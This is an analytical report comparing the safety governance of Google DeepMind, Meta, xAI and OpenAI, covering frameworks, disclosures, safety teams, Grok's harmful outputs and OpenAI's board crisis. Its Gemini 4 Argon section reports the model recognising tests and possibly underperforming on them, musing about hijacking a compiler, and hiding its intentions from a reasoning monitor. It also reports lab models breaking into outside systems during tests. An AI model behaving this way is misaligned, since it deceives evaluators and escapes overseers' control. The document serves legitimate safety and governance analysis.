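Google said in the 2024 version of the Framework that if a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take additional measures such as more precise testing. The second option let Google continue without pausing, but the text at least named a pause as one possible response.

Version 3.1 instead sets out when Google will consider a risk acceptable. For example, a model that could help with a cyberattack needs safeguards against misuse before release but not before further training. Training can continue only if Google is satisfied that the model's weights are secure enough, so inadequate security could still lead to a pause. However, Google decides what is adequate and can cite other companies' security to justify its own.

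The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of outside experts grades AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause even if competitors did not. These companies have very different owners, so Alphabet's ownership of DeepMind is unlikely to be the main reason it loosened its pledge. Competition is a better explanation, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind.

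### Who can stop a release

The Index's reviewers could not tell which body inside Google, if any, could stop a deployment independently of its executives. They recommended that Google establish clear authority over such decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and commission independent audits. The author from the Centre for the Governance of AI had similar complaints about version 3.1, whose governance section is three sentences long and does not explain who can block a release or what happens when teams disagree.

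The February 2025 version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework was more specific than the later one about who would approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. Its examples included DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Naming these bodies again would help outsiders understand the process but would not make it independent. DeepMind's chief operating officer co-chairs the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the other members work for Google.

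This does not prove that the councils are weak, since they may well have delayed or changed models without anyone outside Google hearing about it. But institutional independence would require the power to block a launch even if Pichai objected, and the public documents do not show that they have it.

Version 3.1 also refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind". This may be only a drafting choice, or it may reflect who now makes the final decisions.

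### The Gemini 2.5 Pro model card

Google had promised to publish test results for its models. On 25 March 2025, it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, to the public without a model card, a report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards that other developers often call a system card. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available.

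Google published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. Outside experts criticised it for containing little detail and no results from the tests that the Frontier Safety Framework calls for. Google published a fuller version on 28 April. By then, people had been using the model for more than a month, and outsiders had had no way to check Google's claim that it was safe.

In August 2025, 60 British MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an international pledge it and other developers had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The developers had promised, among other things, to be open about how they assess risks and how governments and other outsiders take part. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers such as the UK government's AI Security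 Institute had examined its models, including Gemini 2.5.

The complaint was largely about disclosure, but Google's reply dealt mostly with testing. Google may have tested the model thoroughly and still published the results late. Calling the model experimental does not excuse the delay, because the label does not make a dangerous model any safer for the public. If a developer can postpone a safety report by using that label, it can easily avoid the promise whenever it is in a hurry.

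It is less clear that Google's ownership of the lab caused the delay. OpenAI, which had no parent company, released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. Both companies were competing closely and releasing models quickly.

Google did better with its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. When it launched the model in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on the Framework's tests. Google concluded that the model had not reached any critical level, although it had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks. The criticism of Gemini 2.5 Pro may have prompted this improvement, but new rules in the European Union and California were also pushing developers to disclose more.

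### Limits on publishing research

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had made it harder for researchers to publish. According to current and former staff, the lab could hold back papers on generative AI for six months if it considered them strategically important, and papers needed approval from more people. One employee said DeepMind had blocked a paper showing Gemini to be less capable or less safe than its rivals, GPT-4 in particular.

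This would be serious if true. But the same employee said that DeepMind had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look like retaliation against OpenAI. Google seems to have wanted to avoid trouble in general, not only to protect Gemini's reputation. A person close to the lab denied that it blocked papers about security weaknesses.

DeepMind has continued to publish some awkward findings. Kramár and colleagues reported that existing probes, which Google wanted to use to protect Gemini, could fail on long inputs. However, they also presented a fix, and a weakness is easier to publish alongside one. Outsiders don't know how many papers DeepMind never released, so it is hard to say how much the restrictions on publishing have affected safety research.

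### Staff influence and the Pentagon deal

Researchers at Google have also tried to influence the company, with little success in the dispute over military work. In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a commitment not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates international norms. Its April 2026 deal with the Pentagon then allowed the military to use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose.

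More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider the deal, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). Alex Turner, who helped write the 2025 plan for AGI safety, resigned in June. He had argued against the deal internally for months and tried to win the support of Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

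Some London staff started a campaign for union recognition in May. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. A union could give researchers some bargaining power that does not depend on a sympathetic executive, though it would probably be more useful for negotiating working conditions than for stopping a model's release.

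Turner, a respected safety researcher, took his objection to a very senior colleague and changed nothing, which shows the limits of the informal influence that Hassabis had come to favour. Yet OpenAI and xAI signed similar deals with the Pentagon, and among the developers Nolan named, only Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. An independent DeepMind might have refused too, but OpenAI made the same choice as Google without having a parent company.

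### The 2026 reorganisation

When Hassabis became chairman on 5 August 2026, Google left the post of DeepMind chief executive empty, and Kavukcuoglu runs the lab as a senior vice president. Pichai wrote in his memo to staff that the company had to "continue to move fast and with clear purpose". Neither he nor Hassabis said in their memos who would be responsible for safety.

Hassabis's departure from the post may have changed less than his title suggests. He told staff that Kavukcuoglu and other leaders had already been running Gemini "for a while". One engineer told Nolan they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini. Google's spokesperson replied that he was present and often in the London office. If the engineer was right, Hassabis had not been closely supervising Gemini for some time before August. But he was still the one person at DeepMind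 with the standing to argue with Pichai in public. As chairman, he can advise on a launch but no longer runs the teams that carry it out.

Kavukcuoglu also took over a lab that was behind schedule. Google had promised in May to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June, but it still had not done so in August. Three engineers blamed the delay on the company's failure to make coding a priority, and none mentioned safety testing. A new head under pressure to catch up could be tempted to shorten safety testing, although there is no evidence that Kavukcuoglu has done so.

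Dean left Google at the same time to co-found a public benefit corporation that will work on automating research, with Alphabet as a founding investor. Nolan reported that Dean said being outside a public company would give his team more freedom to make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He was discussing his new company, not the safety of Gemini, but he knows well how much freedom Google gives its scientists.

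Later in August the Wall Street Journal reported that Google would move DeepMind's responsibility team into global affairs, the division that runs lobbying and public policy (summarised in Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team*, 2026). The team tests whether Google's models can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building, and some asked to move to research groups instead. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) added that employees feared they would be less able to identify cybersecurity threats in new models.

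The staff's concern about access resembles an argument that Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made. In 2024 he announced in *Building for our AI future* that some responsible-AI teams would move from Google Research to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Testers who work near the developers learn about new abilities early and can examine a model while it is still easy to change, whereas a team in another division may get the model only when it is nearly finished and its launch date is set.

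There is a case for moving the team, because its members had worked in the same unit as the people who wanted to launch Gemini, and ultimately under the same boss. Companies often keep auditors apart from the departments they audit for this reason. But global affairs is an odd place for the team, because that department's job includes persuading governments that Google is trustworthy, which gives its managers a reason to prefer reassuring results. A unit reporting to Alphabet's board would have separated the testers from the product teams without this conflict.

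King gave staff assurances about access, computing power and headcount. These are the right things to protect, because testers can do little without early access to a model, enough chips to run it and enough people to study the results. But the assurances will last only as long as Google is willing to honour them, and DeepMind Health lost its outside reviewers in an earlier reorganisation. Google could make the assurances easier to believe by publishing the team's size each year and the date the team received each new model.

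### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its next flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, a few weeks after the transfer. It released the model first to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Kavukcuoglu wrote that a model this capable needed a phased release.

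Google had lost ground to its competitors but was still willing to wait before selling its best model widely, which counts in favour of its safety performance. Its reasons for waiting are less clear. Outside pressure may have mattered as much as anything its safety staff did, since Anthropic had already restricted its Mythos Preview model in a similar way, and Pichai had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House the day before the announcement.

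Google also disclosed far more than it had for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dragan, one of the researchers who had described the alignment team in 2024, co-wrote the company's public post about the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). According to Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the model card has 14 pages and the accompanying safety report has 217. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing, methods for monitoring the model, and the possibility that it recognised tests and deliberately did badly on them. It also has a long section on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, the responsibility team's area. The transfer did not end that work, though the team may have done much of the testing before it moved.

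Mowshowitz thought Argon was very good at resisting prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material a model reads to make it act against its user. He was more worried that Argon often recognised when it was being tested. In one case, it reasoned that hijacking a compiler, a program that turns code into working software, would make it a famous example of deceptive AI in a research paper. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. The danger of relying on tests is real, since Gemini got into outside companies' systems during a test in 2026.

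Argon could often hide its intentions from a system monitoring its written reasoning when it had a reason to, but doing so made it worse at hard tasks. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues had found something similar with earlier models. The result supports the lab's decision to invest in monitoring, but it also means Google cannot rely on monitoring alone, particularly for harmful tasks that are easy for Argon.

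Google could not rule out that Argon had reached several of the Framework's thresholds. Someone at Google therefore had to decide that the remaining risk was acceptable, and the Framework does not identify that person or group. Mowshowitz also complained that the safety report contained many scores with too little explanation to interpret them. He thought Google had switched between older Gemini models when making comparisons so that Argon always came out ahead, most clearly on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Nobody outside Google knows who chose these comparisons. Companies made flattering comparisons long before Google moved the team, though staff who objected to the transfer might see the influence of a public-policy division in these choices.

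## Meta and xAI: labs inside companies controlled by one founder

Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk holds most of the votes in xAI's parent company. Each therefore has the final say over a risky model, whereas at Google it is hard to tell who does. This leaves the Meta and xAI labs without institutional independence. If control by a founder largely determined how a lab handles safety, the two labs should have similar safety records.

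The Future of Life Institute gave Meta and xAI each an overall D in its December 2025 AI Safety Index, ranking xAI fourth and Meta sixth of eight companies, as Kulp reported in *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025). In the next edition, in July 2026, Meta rose to fourth of nine with a D+, and xAI fell to seventh with an F.

| Area graded in July 2026 | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D+ | D- |
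| Current harms | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | C- | D |
| Existential safety | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | D+ | D |

The rankings exaggerate Meta's progress, since it climbed two places by improving from a D to a D+. Part of that improvement may reflect better disclosure rather than better safety. In 2025 Meta was the only one of the five American companies that did not answer the Institute's questionnaire, according to Kulp. In 2026 Meta answered it and xAI did not, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Meta used its answers to describe an unpublished whistleblowing policy. The Institute had also started grading companies on major safety incidents, which was bound to hurt xAI.

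Axios cautioned that the Institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, so its panel may be harsher than other experts. But a harsh panel would not explain why the two companies moved in opposite directions, and several of xAI's failures happened in public.

### Meta's move from open research to superintelligence

Facebook, as Meta was then called, opened an AI research lab in 2013 under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Its researchers published their work freely, and Meta later let outsiders download the weights of its Llama models. Meta could afford this because it makes its money from advertising rather than selling access to models. Open weights allow outside researchers to examine a model closely, but Meta cannot recall a model that people have downloaded or stop them from removing its safeguards.

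Zuckerberg changed course in 2025, after developers were disappointed with Llama 4. In June he combined Meta's AI groups into Meta Superintelligence Labs, named after its goal of building AI far more capable than people. He put it under a new chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who had run Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just agreed to buy a 49% stake for about $14 billion. Few chief executives could commit so much money to a change of direction without opposition from shareholders. LeCun left within a few months to start his own company.

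The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. *Meta unveils Muse Spark in strategic pivot to closed models* (AI the News That's Fit to Prompt, 2026) describes it as Meta's first closed release, meaning that people could use it on Meta's servers but not download it. Meta can monitor how people use a closed model, fix it after launch, and withdraw it if something goes badly wrong. In July 2025, Zuckerberg had cited safety as a reason Meta would need to be careful about what it made open. But a closed model is also harder for competitors to copy, so safety may not have been his main motive.

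### Meta's safety framework

Meta published its first safety framework in February 2025, four months before Zuckerberg created the new lab. Meta and xAI had promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to produce one. Meta's Frontier AI Framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached the highest level of risk.

In April 2026 Meta replaced this document with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which also covers loss of human control. Meta assigns each model to one of three risk levels. A model is "high" risk if releasing it could substantially help someone cause one of the catastrophes Meta describes. It is "critical" if continuing to develop it could do this even without release. It is also "critical" if releasing it would make such a catastrophe possible in a way nothing else could, and Meta cannot reduce that risk. All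 other models are "moderate or lower".

Meta considers only dangers that pass four tests, according to the Future of Life Institute's summary. Meta must be able to trace a plausible route to the harm and simulate it. The harm must also be catastrophic, impossible to bring about today without general-purpose AI, and either immediate or irreparable. These tests keep attention on the worst dangers, but they leave out harm that builds up slowly across millions of users, which is probably the kind Meta's products are most likely to cause.

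The Index's reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They criticized Meta for narrowing the range of risks it would consider, not disclosing its thresholds and retreating from its pledge to pause. They also noted that the framework gives the board no power over releases. This matters less at Meta than at a company with many small shareholders, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to choose the board.

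It is unclear how much credit Zuckerberg deserves for the fuller framework. The reviewers noticed that Meta took the risks of advanced AI more seriously after the change of leadership. But Meta had started writing frameworks before then, and the new disclosure rules that may have improved Google's reporting applied to Meta too.

### What Meta disclosed about Muse Spark

Meta published a safety report on Muse Spark. PulseAugur's *Meta AI releases Muse Spark safety report*, an AI-written summary and therefore weak evidence, describes an elevated risk that the model could help with chemical and biological attacks. By this account, Meta added safeguards and checked them before release. It also tested whether the model recognised that it was being tested and how well it resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. According to the Future of Life Institute, outside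 evaluators had access to several versions of the model before it came out.

The new framework is dated 7 April, the same week Meta released Muse Spark, so Meta must have done most of its testing before the public could read the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether Meta set its thresholds before it saw the results.

The Index's reviewers found that Meta had not tested whether its models could manipulate people, a strange gap for a company whose products compete for attention. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, has a benchmark for one kind of manipulation, the political kind. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reports that Muse Spark 1.1, an update Meta released in July, scored better than any other model on the center's benchmark because its answers were the most consistent across controversial topics. This result is evidence of how the model behaves, which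 a well-written framework cannot provide.

Meta has also promised to publish a description of how its models should behave, including whether they should accept being shut down. It had not done so by early June 2026, when evidence collection for the Index ended. Meta does little alignment work for a company of its size. The Institute counted nine safety papers from Meta since 2023, against 40 from Google DeepMind and 46 from Anthropic. One of Meta's nine appeared in 2025 and three in the first months of 2026. The new lab may be doing more, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

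In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If this is accurate, it is a good example of how a controlling founder could make a lab safer, because Zuckerberg could delay the model without worrying that impatient shareholders would remove him. But he mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry did not need a general slowdown, which gave him a reason to show that Meta could restrain itself. The security concern was plausible, since one of Meta's models got into another company's systems during a test that year. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what Meta found, who asked for the delay and what the company fixed before going ahead.

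### Meta's chatbot rules for children

Meta's most serious AI scandal concerned a danger outside its framework. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules permitted its chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public-policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document, which was more than 200 pages long. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

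Better testing for hidden flaws would not have prevented this, because the people responsible for setting limits on Meta's chatbots had written bad ones and several departments had approved them.

US senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation. In September the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered Meta and six other companies, including xAI, to explain how they protected children who used companion chatbots. Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussions of self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

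That month a New Mexico court unsealed filings from the state attorney general's lawsuit against Meta. The filings alleged that Zuckerberg had personally approved giving minors access to chatbot companions for romantic and sexual purposes, despite repeated warnings from Meta's integrity staff, who work to prevent harm to users. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the attorney general was cherry-picking documents to present an inaccurate picture. Before the trial, Meta asked the judge to bar any mention of AI chatbots.

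The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its platforms and endangered children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. Because the verdict concerned Meta's platforms in general, it does not establish what Zuckerberg decided about chatbots. If the state's allegation is correct, Meta's staff were competent enough to see the danger but had no authority to act on it. The fine alone is unlikely to change this, since Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $375 million every two days.

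### The non-disparagement agreement

Staff who lose an argument inside a company can sometimes warn the public, but Meta has made this risky. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left. In 2025 she published a memoir, *Careless People*. Meta claimed that she had broken the agreement and obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that prohibits her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta. She faces a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta has called the book a mixture of old claims and false accusations.

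The memoir is mainly about Facebook's politics and management, but an AI researcher who had signed a similar agreement might well hesitate to criticise Meta's models in public. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers complained that Meta's conduct undermined a reasonable whistleblowing policy. The policy scored 4.7 out of 10 for quality, not far below Anthropic's 5.7 and OpenAI's 5.4. It scored zero on whether it made clear that such agreements cannot stop someone from reporting a safety problem.

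Meta told the Institute that it was developing a confidential way for staff to report catastrophic dangers and breaches of its framework. Those reports will go to several people, including the chief AI officer, who runs the lab that staff would be complaining about. Reporting to directors whom Zuckerberg could not remove would protect staff better, but Meta has no such directors.

### How xAI changed hands

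xAI's legal owner has changed while the man in charge has stayed the same. Musk incorporated the company in Nevada in March 2023. A month later it became a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of a public benefit corporation, and its stated purpose was to have a positive effect on society and the environment. In May 2024 it dropped that status without announcing it. xAI nevertheless described itself as a benefit corporation in its lawsuit against OpenAI as late as May 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute.

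Giving up benefit corporation status may have changed little in practice, because Musk controlled xAI and usually only shareholders can enforce a benefit corporation's duty to the public. It did free xAI from Nevada's requirement to report on the public benefits it provides. The episode is stronger evidence about xAI's candour, since the company misdescribed its own legal form in court, which makes its descriptions of its safeguards hard to trust.

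In March 2025 xAI bought Musk's social network, X, in a deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. Musk said the two companies' futures were intertwined. xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, partly on posts from X, and Grok replies publicly to users there. Grok had been available on X since 2023, so the merger mostly formalised an existing relationship. It also made one company responsible for both building Grok and removing Grok's posts from X when necessary.

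SpaceX bought the combined company on 2 February 2026 in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at roughly $250 billion. Musk presented the purchase largely as a step towards putting data centres in space. He controlled both buyer and seller, as he had when xAI bought X, so neither deal involved an independent buyer who could have demanded better safety practices.

### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok's problems in 2025 started with its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. In February somebody changed the prompt, and Grok briefly censored unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. After another change in May, it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI described both changes as unauthorised. After the second, it published Grok's system prompts and promised to keep them up to date and to review changes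 more strictly.

On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made other antisemitic remarks. xAI deleted posts, restricted Grok's replies and apologised. It said that, because of an update to the code around the model, Grok had for 16 hours followed outdated instructions not to worry about offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. As a result, xAI said, Grok had copied the views of extremist users. The company said it had removed the instructions and redesigned that part of the system.

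By this account the underlying model was not to blame, but xAI had failed to catch a harmful instruction less than two months after promising stricter reviews, which reflects poorly on its competence. The instructions also fitted what Musk wanted from Grok. He had complained publicly that it repeated the mainstream media, and a few days before the incident he announced that it had improved significantly. There is no public evidence that he wrote them, but staff who know the owner wants a less cautious chatbot may be reluctant to object to one.

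Governments did little in response. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Within a week of the antisemitic posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

xAI's decision to publish its prompts still deserves credit. Meta, Google and OpenAI do not publish the system prompts of their deployed models, according to the Future of Life Institute. Publication lets outsiders spot a bad instruction, though usually only after Grok has started following it.

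### The sexualised images

In late December 2025 users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it often did so in public replies. Over one 24-hour period Grok produced about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudifying images an hour. Researchers estimated that it created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, including around 23,000 that depicted children. In August 2025 xAI had already released an image and video generator with a "spicy" setting that allowed sexual material.

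The company first blamed its users, posting on 4 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. A few days later it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers. On 15 January it announced that it had stopped Grok's account on X from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Musk said he was not aware of Grok generating any naked images of minors. The Guardian then found that people could still make sexualised images in the separate Grok app and share them on X.

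Any developer could have predicted that some people would ask for such images, even if it is reasonable to hold users responsible for their requests. xAI restricted the feature once it decided to, so the delay seems to have had more to do with priorities than with technical difficulty. An independent social network might have suspended a chatbot that behaved like this, but Grok's maker owned X, so governments and app store operators were among the few outsiders who could cut Grok off quickly.

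Regulators reacted more strongly than they had in July. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's online-safety regulator, and the European Commission opened investigations into X, and California's attorney general opened one into xAI. In March three teenagers filed a class action alleging that Grok had used their photos to produce and distribute child sexual abuse material.

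### xAI's risk framework and safety staff

xAI published its current Risk Management Framework in August 2025. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and in one respect it is more precise than Meta's or Google's. xAI defines a catastrophic misuse of AI as one that poses a real risk of more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For chemical and biological weapons, it lists five steps at which Grok should withhold detailed help.

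However, xAI does not explain who decides what to do when a model crosses a threshold, or whether the company would then cancel a release. The Index's reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They also found that xAI had published no data on whether its models could carry out AI research, and saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The Institute found no safety papers from the company. Even if strictly enforced, the framework would not have applied to the sexualised images, because they fall outside the kinds of disaster it covers.

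The safety team had been small for some time. CNN reported in January 2026 that three of its members had announced their departures in the weeks before the image scandal. In February, former employees told The Verge that the company had come to neglect safety and that Musk saw safeguards as a form of censorship. Musk has replied to such criticism that safety is everybody's job at xAI, not the task of a separate department. Engineers should all care about safety, but somebody still has to run the tests and have the authority to delay a launch. If xAI has no such person, that decision falls to Musk by default.

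### What the change of owner explains

The dates do not support blaming SpaceX for xAI's fall in the Index, even though the purchase came between the two editions. xAI's weaknesses were already public before the sale. It had dropped its benefit corporation status in 2024, its risk framework was nearly six months old when SpaceX took over, and the sexualised images appeared in the weeks before the sale.

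xAI may have become less open since then. It answered the Institute's questionnaire in 2025 but not in 2026. In July 2026 it released Grok 4.5 without a transparency report, according to the Midas Project, a watchdog group, which argued that this may have broken California law. Center for AI Safety, whose director has advised xAI, reported the group's claim. A parent company preparing to sell shares to the public might have been expected to insist on better paperwork. But xAI's published collection of system prompts had not changed since December 2025, so this decline too may have begun before the sale.

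Zuckerberg controlled Meta both when its staff approved the chatbot rules and when outside evaluators tested Muse Spark. Meta's grades therefore improved because the company made different decisions under the same owner and because new laws put pressure on it. Zuckerberg could reverse many of those decisions without asking anyone. Disclosure laws now make it harder for him to stop publishing a framework, but they would not prevent him from releasing a model against his safety staff's advice.

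## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit, and what it could stop

OpenAI's founders gave a nonprofit board the final say to prevent the kind of control that Zuckerberg has at Meta. DeepMind's founders had wanted a similar arrangement from Google. In 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within five days. OpenAI has since changed its legal structure, and in September 2026 it gave up a major release because the model had behaved badly in tests.

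### The original design

Altman, Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Its directors owed their duty to its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The lab soon needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors while the nonprofit stayed in control.

The subsidiary was a "capped-profit" company. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit also owned the company that managed the subsidiary, which left investors with no say in who ran it. OpenAI warned them in writing that its mission came before profit and that they would be wise to think of their investment as a donation. A majority of the nonprofit's directors had to be independent, meaning they held no stake in the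 business.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. It ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, sold access to those models, and built them into its own products under licence. It had no vote and no seat on OpenAI's board. The licence did not cover AGI, and the board would decide when OpenAI had built it. DeepMind's contract with Google had also depended on somebody recognising AGI, but Microsoft could not remove the people who would make that decision at OpenAI.

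The board was legally independent and could refuse a launch or dismiss the chief executive without asking any investor. In practice, though, it had no computing power of its own and relied on Altman and his staff to tell it what the company was doing.

### The joint safety board and the Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before either company released them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in Bing with some users in India without first getting the board's approval.

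Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times in 2024 that the safety board found out through reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely. A Microsoft spokesman at first denied that the test had used GPT-4, but later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of the model and that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

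OpenAI's own directors knew even less. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that one director heard about the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman had not mentioned it. Hagey also reported that Altman had told the directors the safety board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. When Helen Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

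The test in India was small and caused no reported serious harm. But Microsoft owned the servers and the search engine, so it could launch a model whenever it liked. OpenAI's board's main threat would have been to end the partnership, but OpenAI would then have lost its computing power.

Senior staff could also try to avoid the review. Mira Murati testified in Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose and went to trial in 2026. She said that while she was OpenAI's chief technology officer, Altman told her, untruthfully, that the company's lawyers had said a new model did not need to go to the safety board. This is her account of a private conversation, although Hagey had reported that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer at the time. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its founding promises.

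### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also OpenAI's chief scientist. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

The law firm WilmerHale, which later investigated for the new board, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion in removing Altman, although his conduct did not require it. It also found that they removed him because they no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of its work. The loss of trust still mattered for safety, because a board has no good way to supervise safety reviews if it cannot believe what its chief executive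 says about them.

In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

The decision collapsed over a weekend. On the Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he would hire Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, to lead a new lab, and Microsoft indicated that it had jobs for the rest of OpenAI's staff too. More than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever himself, signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned.

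Microsoft could make this offer because it already had a licence to OpenAI's technology and ran the machines OpenAI depended on. Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher that Microsoft had the rights and the capability to continue even if OpenAI disappeared. The directors could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but the company would have been almost empty, and its former staff would have been doing much the same work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority.

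Employees also had money at stake, because the crisis endangered a sale of staff shares that OpenAI was arranging at a valuation of $86 billion. Many were probably also loyal to Altman, and the directors made it easy to side with him by refusing to explain their decision. According to Sutskever, Toner told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. She was arguably right about a nonprofit's duty, but few employees were likely to accept this from a board that would not tell them what the danger was.

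Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. Messages made public through Musk's lawsuit show that Microsoft executives had discussed candidates for the new board with Altman. Microsoft also gained an observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024. The seat carried no vote, but Microsoft had considerable influence over who sat on the board.

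A board might find it easier to delay a model than to dismiss a chief executive. Hundreds of people were willing to leave over the dismissal of a popular leader, but they seem unlikely to do so over a two-month launch delay. The crisis is therefore stronger evidence about the board's power to dismiss a chief executive than about its authority over releases. The two are connected, however, because a chief executive who has survived dismissal has less reason to fear the board when it next objects to a launch.

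### The promise of computing power for Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher. The team would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it was based only on the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so its share of the total would shrink as the company acquired more chips. If OpenAI's supply grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of it. OpenAI also did not explain how it would spread the amount over the four years, so it could claim to be on schedule in any given month.

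Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever left the same week, and OpenAI dissolved the team. That month Fortune reported, citing several people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more. In 2026 the New Yorker reported that four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power.

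These figures come from former insiders, some of whom left unhappy, and OpenAI has not published numbers that would confirm or refute them. The 1% to 2% might also be a share of a larger total than the one in the promise. Even allowing for this, a team publicly promised this much computing power should not have had to struggle to get chips within a year.

The nonprofit board could in principle have enforced the promise, but Sutskever, the director with the strongest reason to enforce it, lost his seat four months after OpenAI made the promise. The remaining directors would have needed regular reports on who was using the company's chips, and a part-time board is unlikely to request these unless somebody tells it there is a problem. OpenAI could have made the promise enforceable by fixing the amount for each year and letting an auditor check it.

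### The 2025 restructuring

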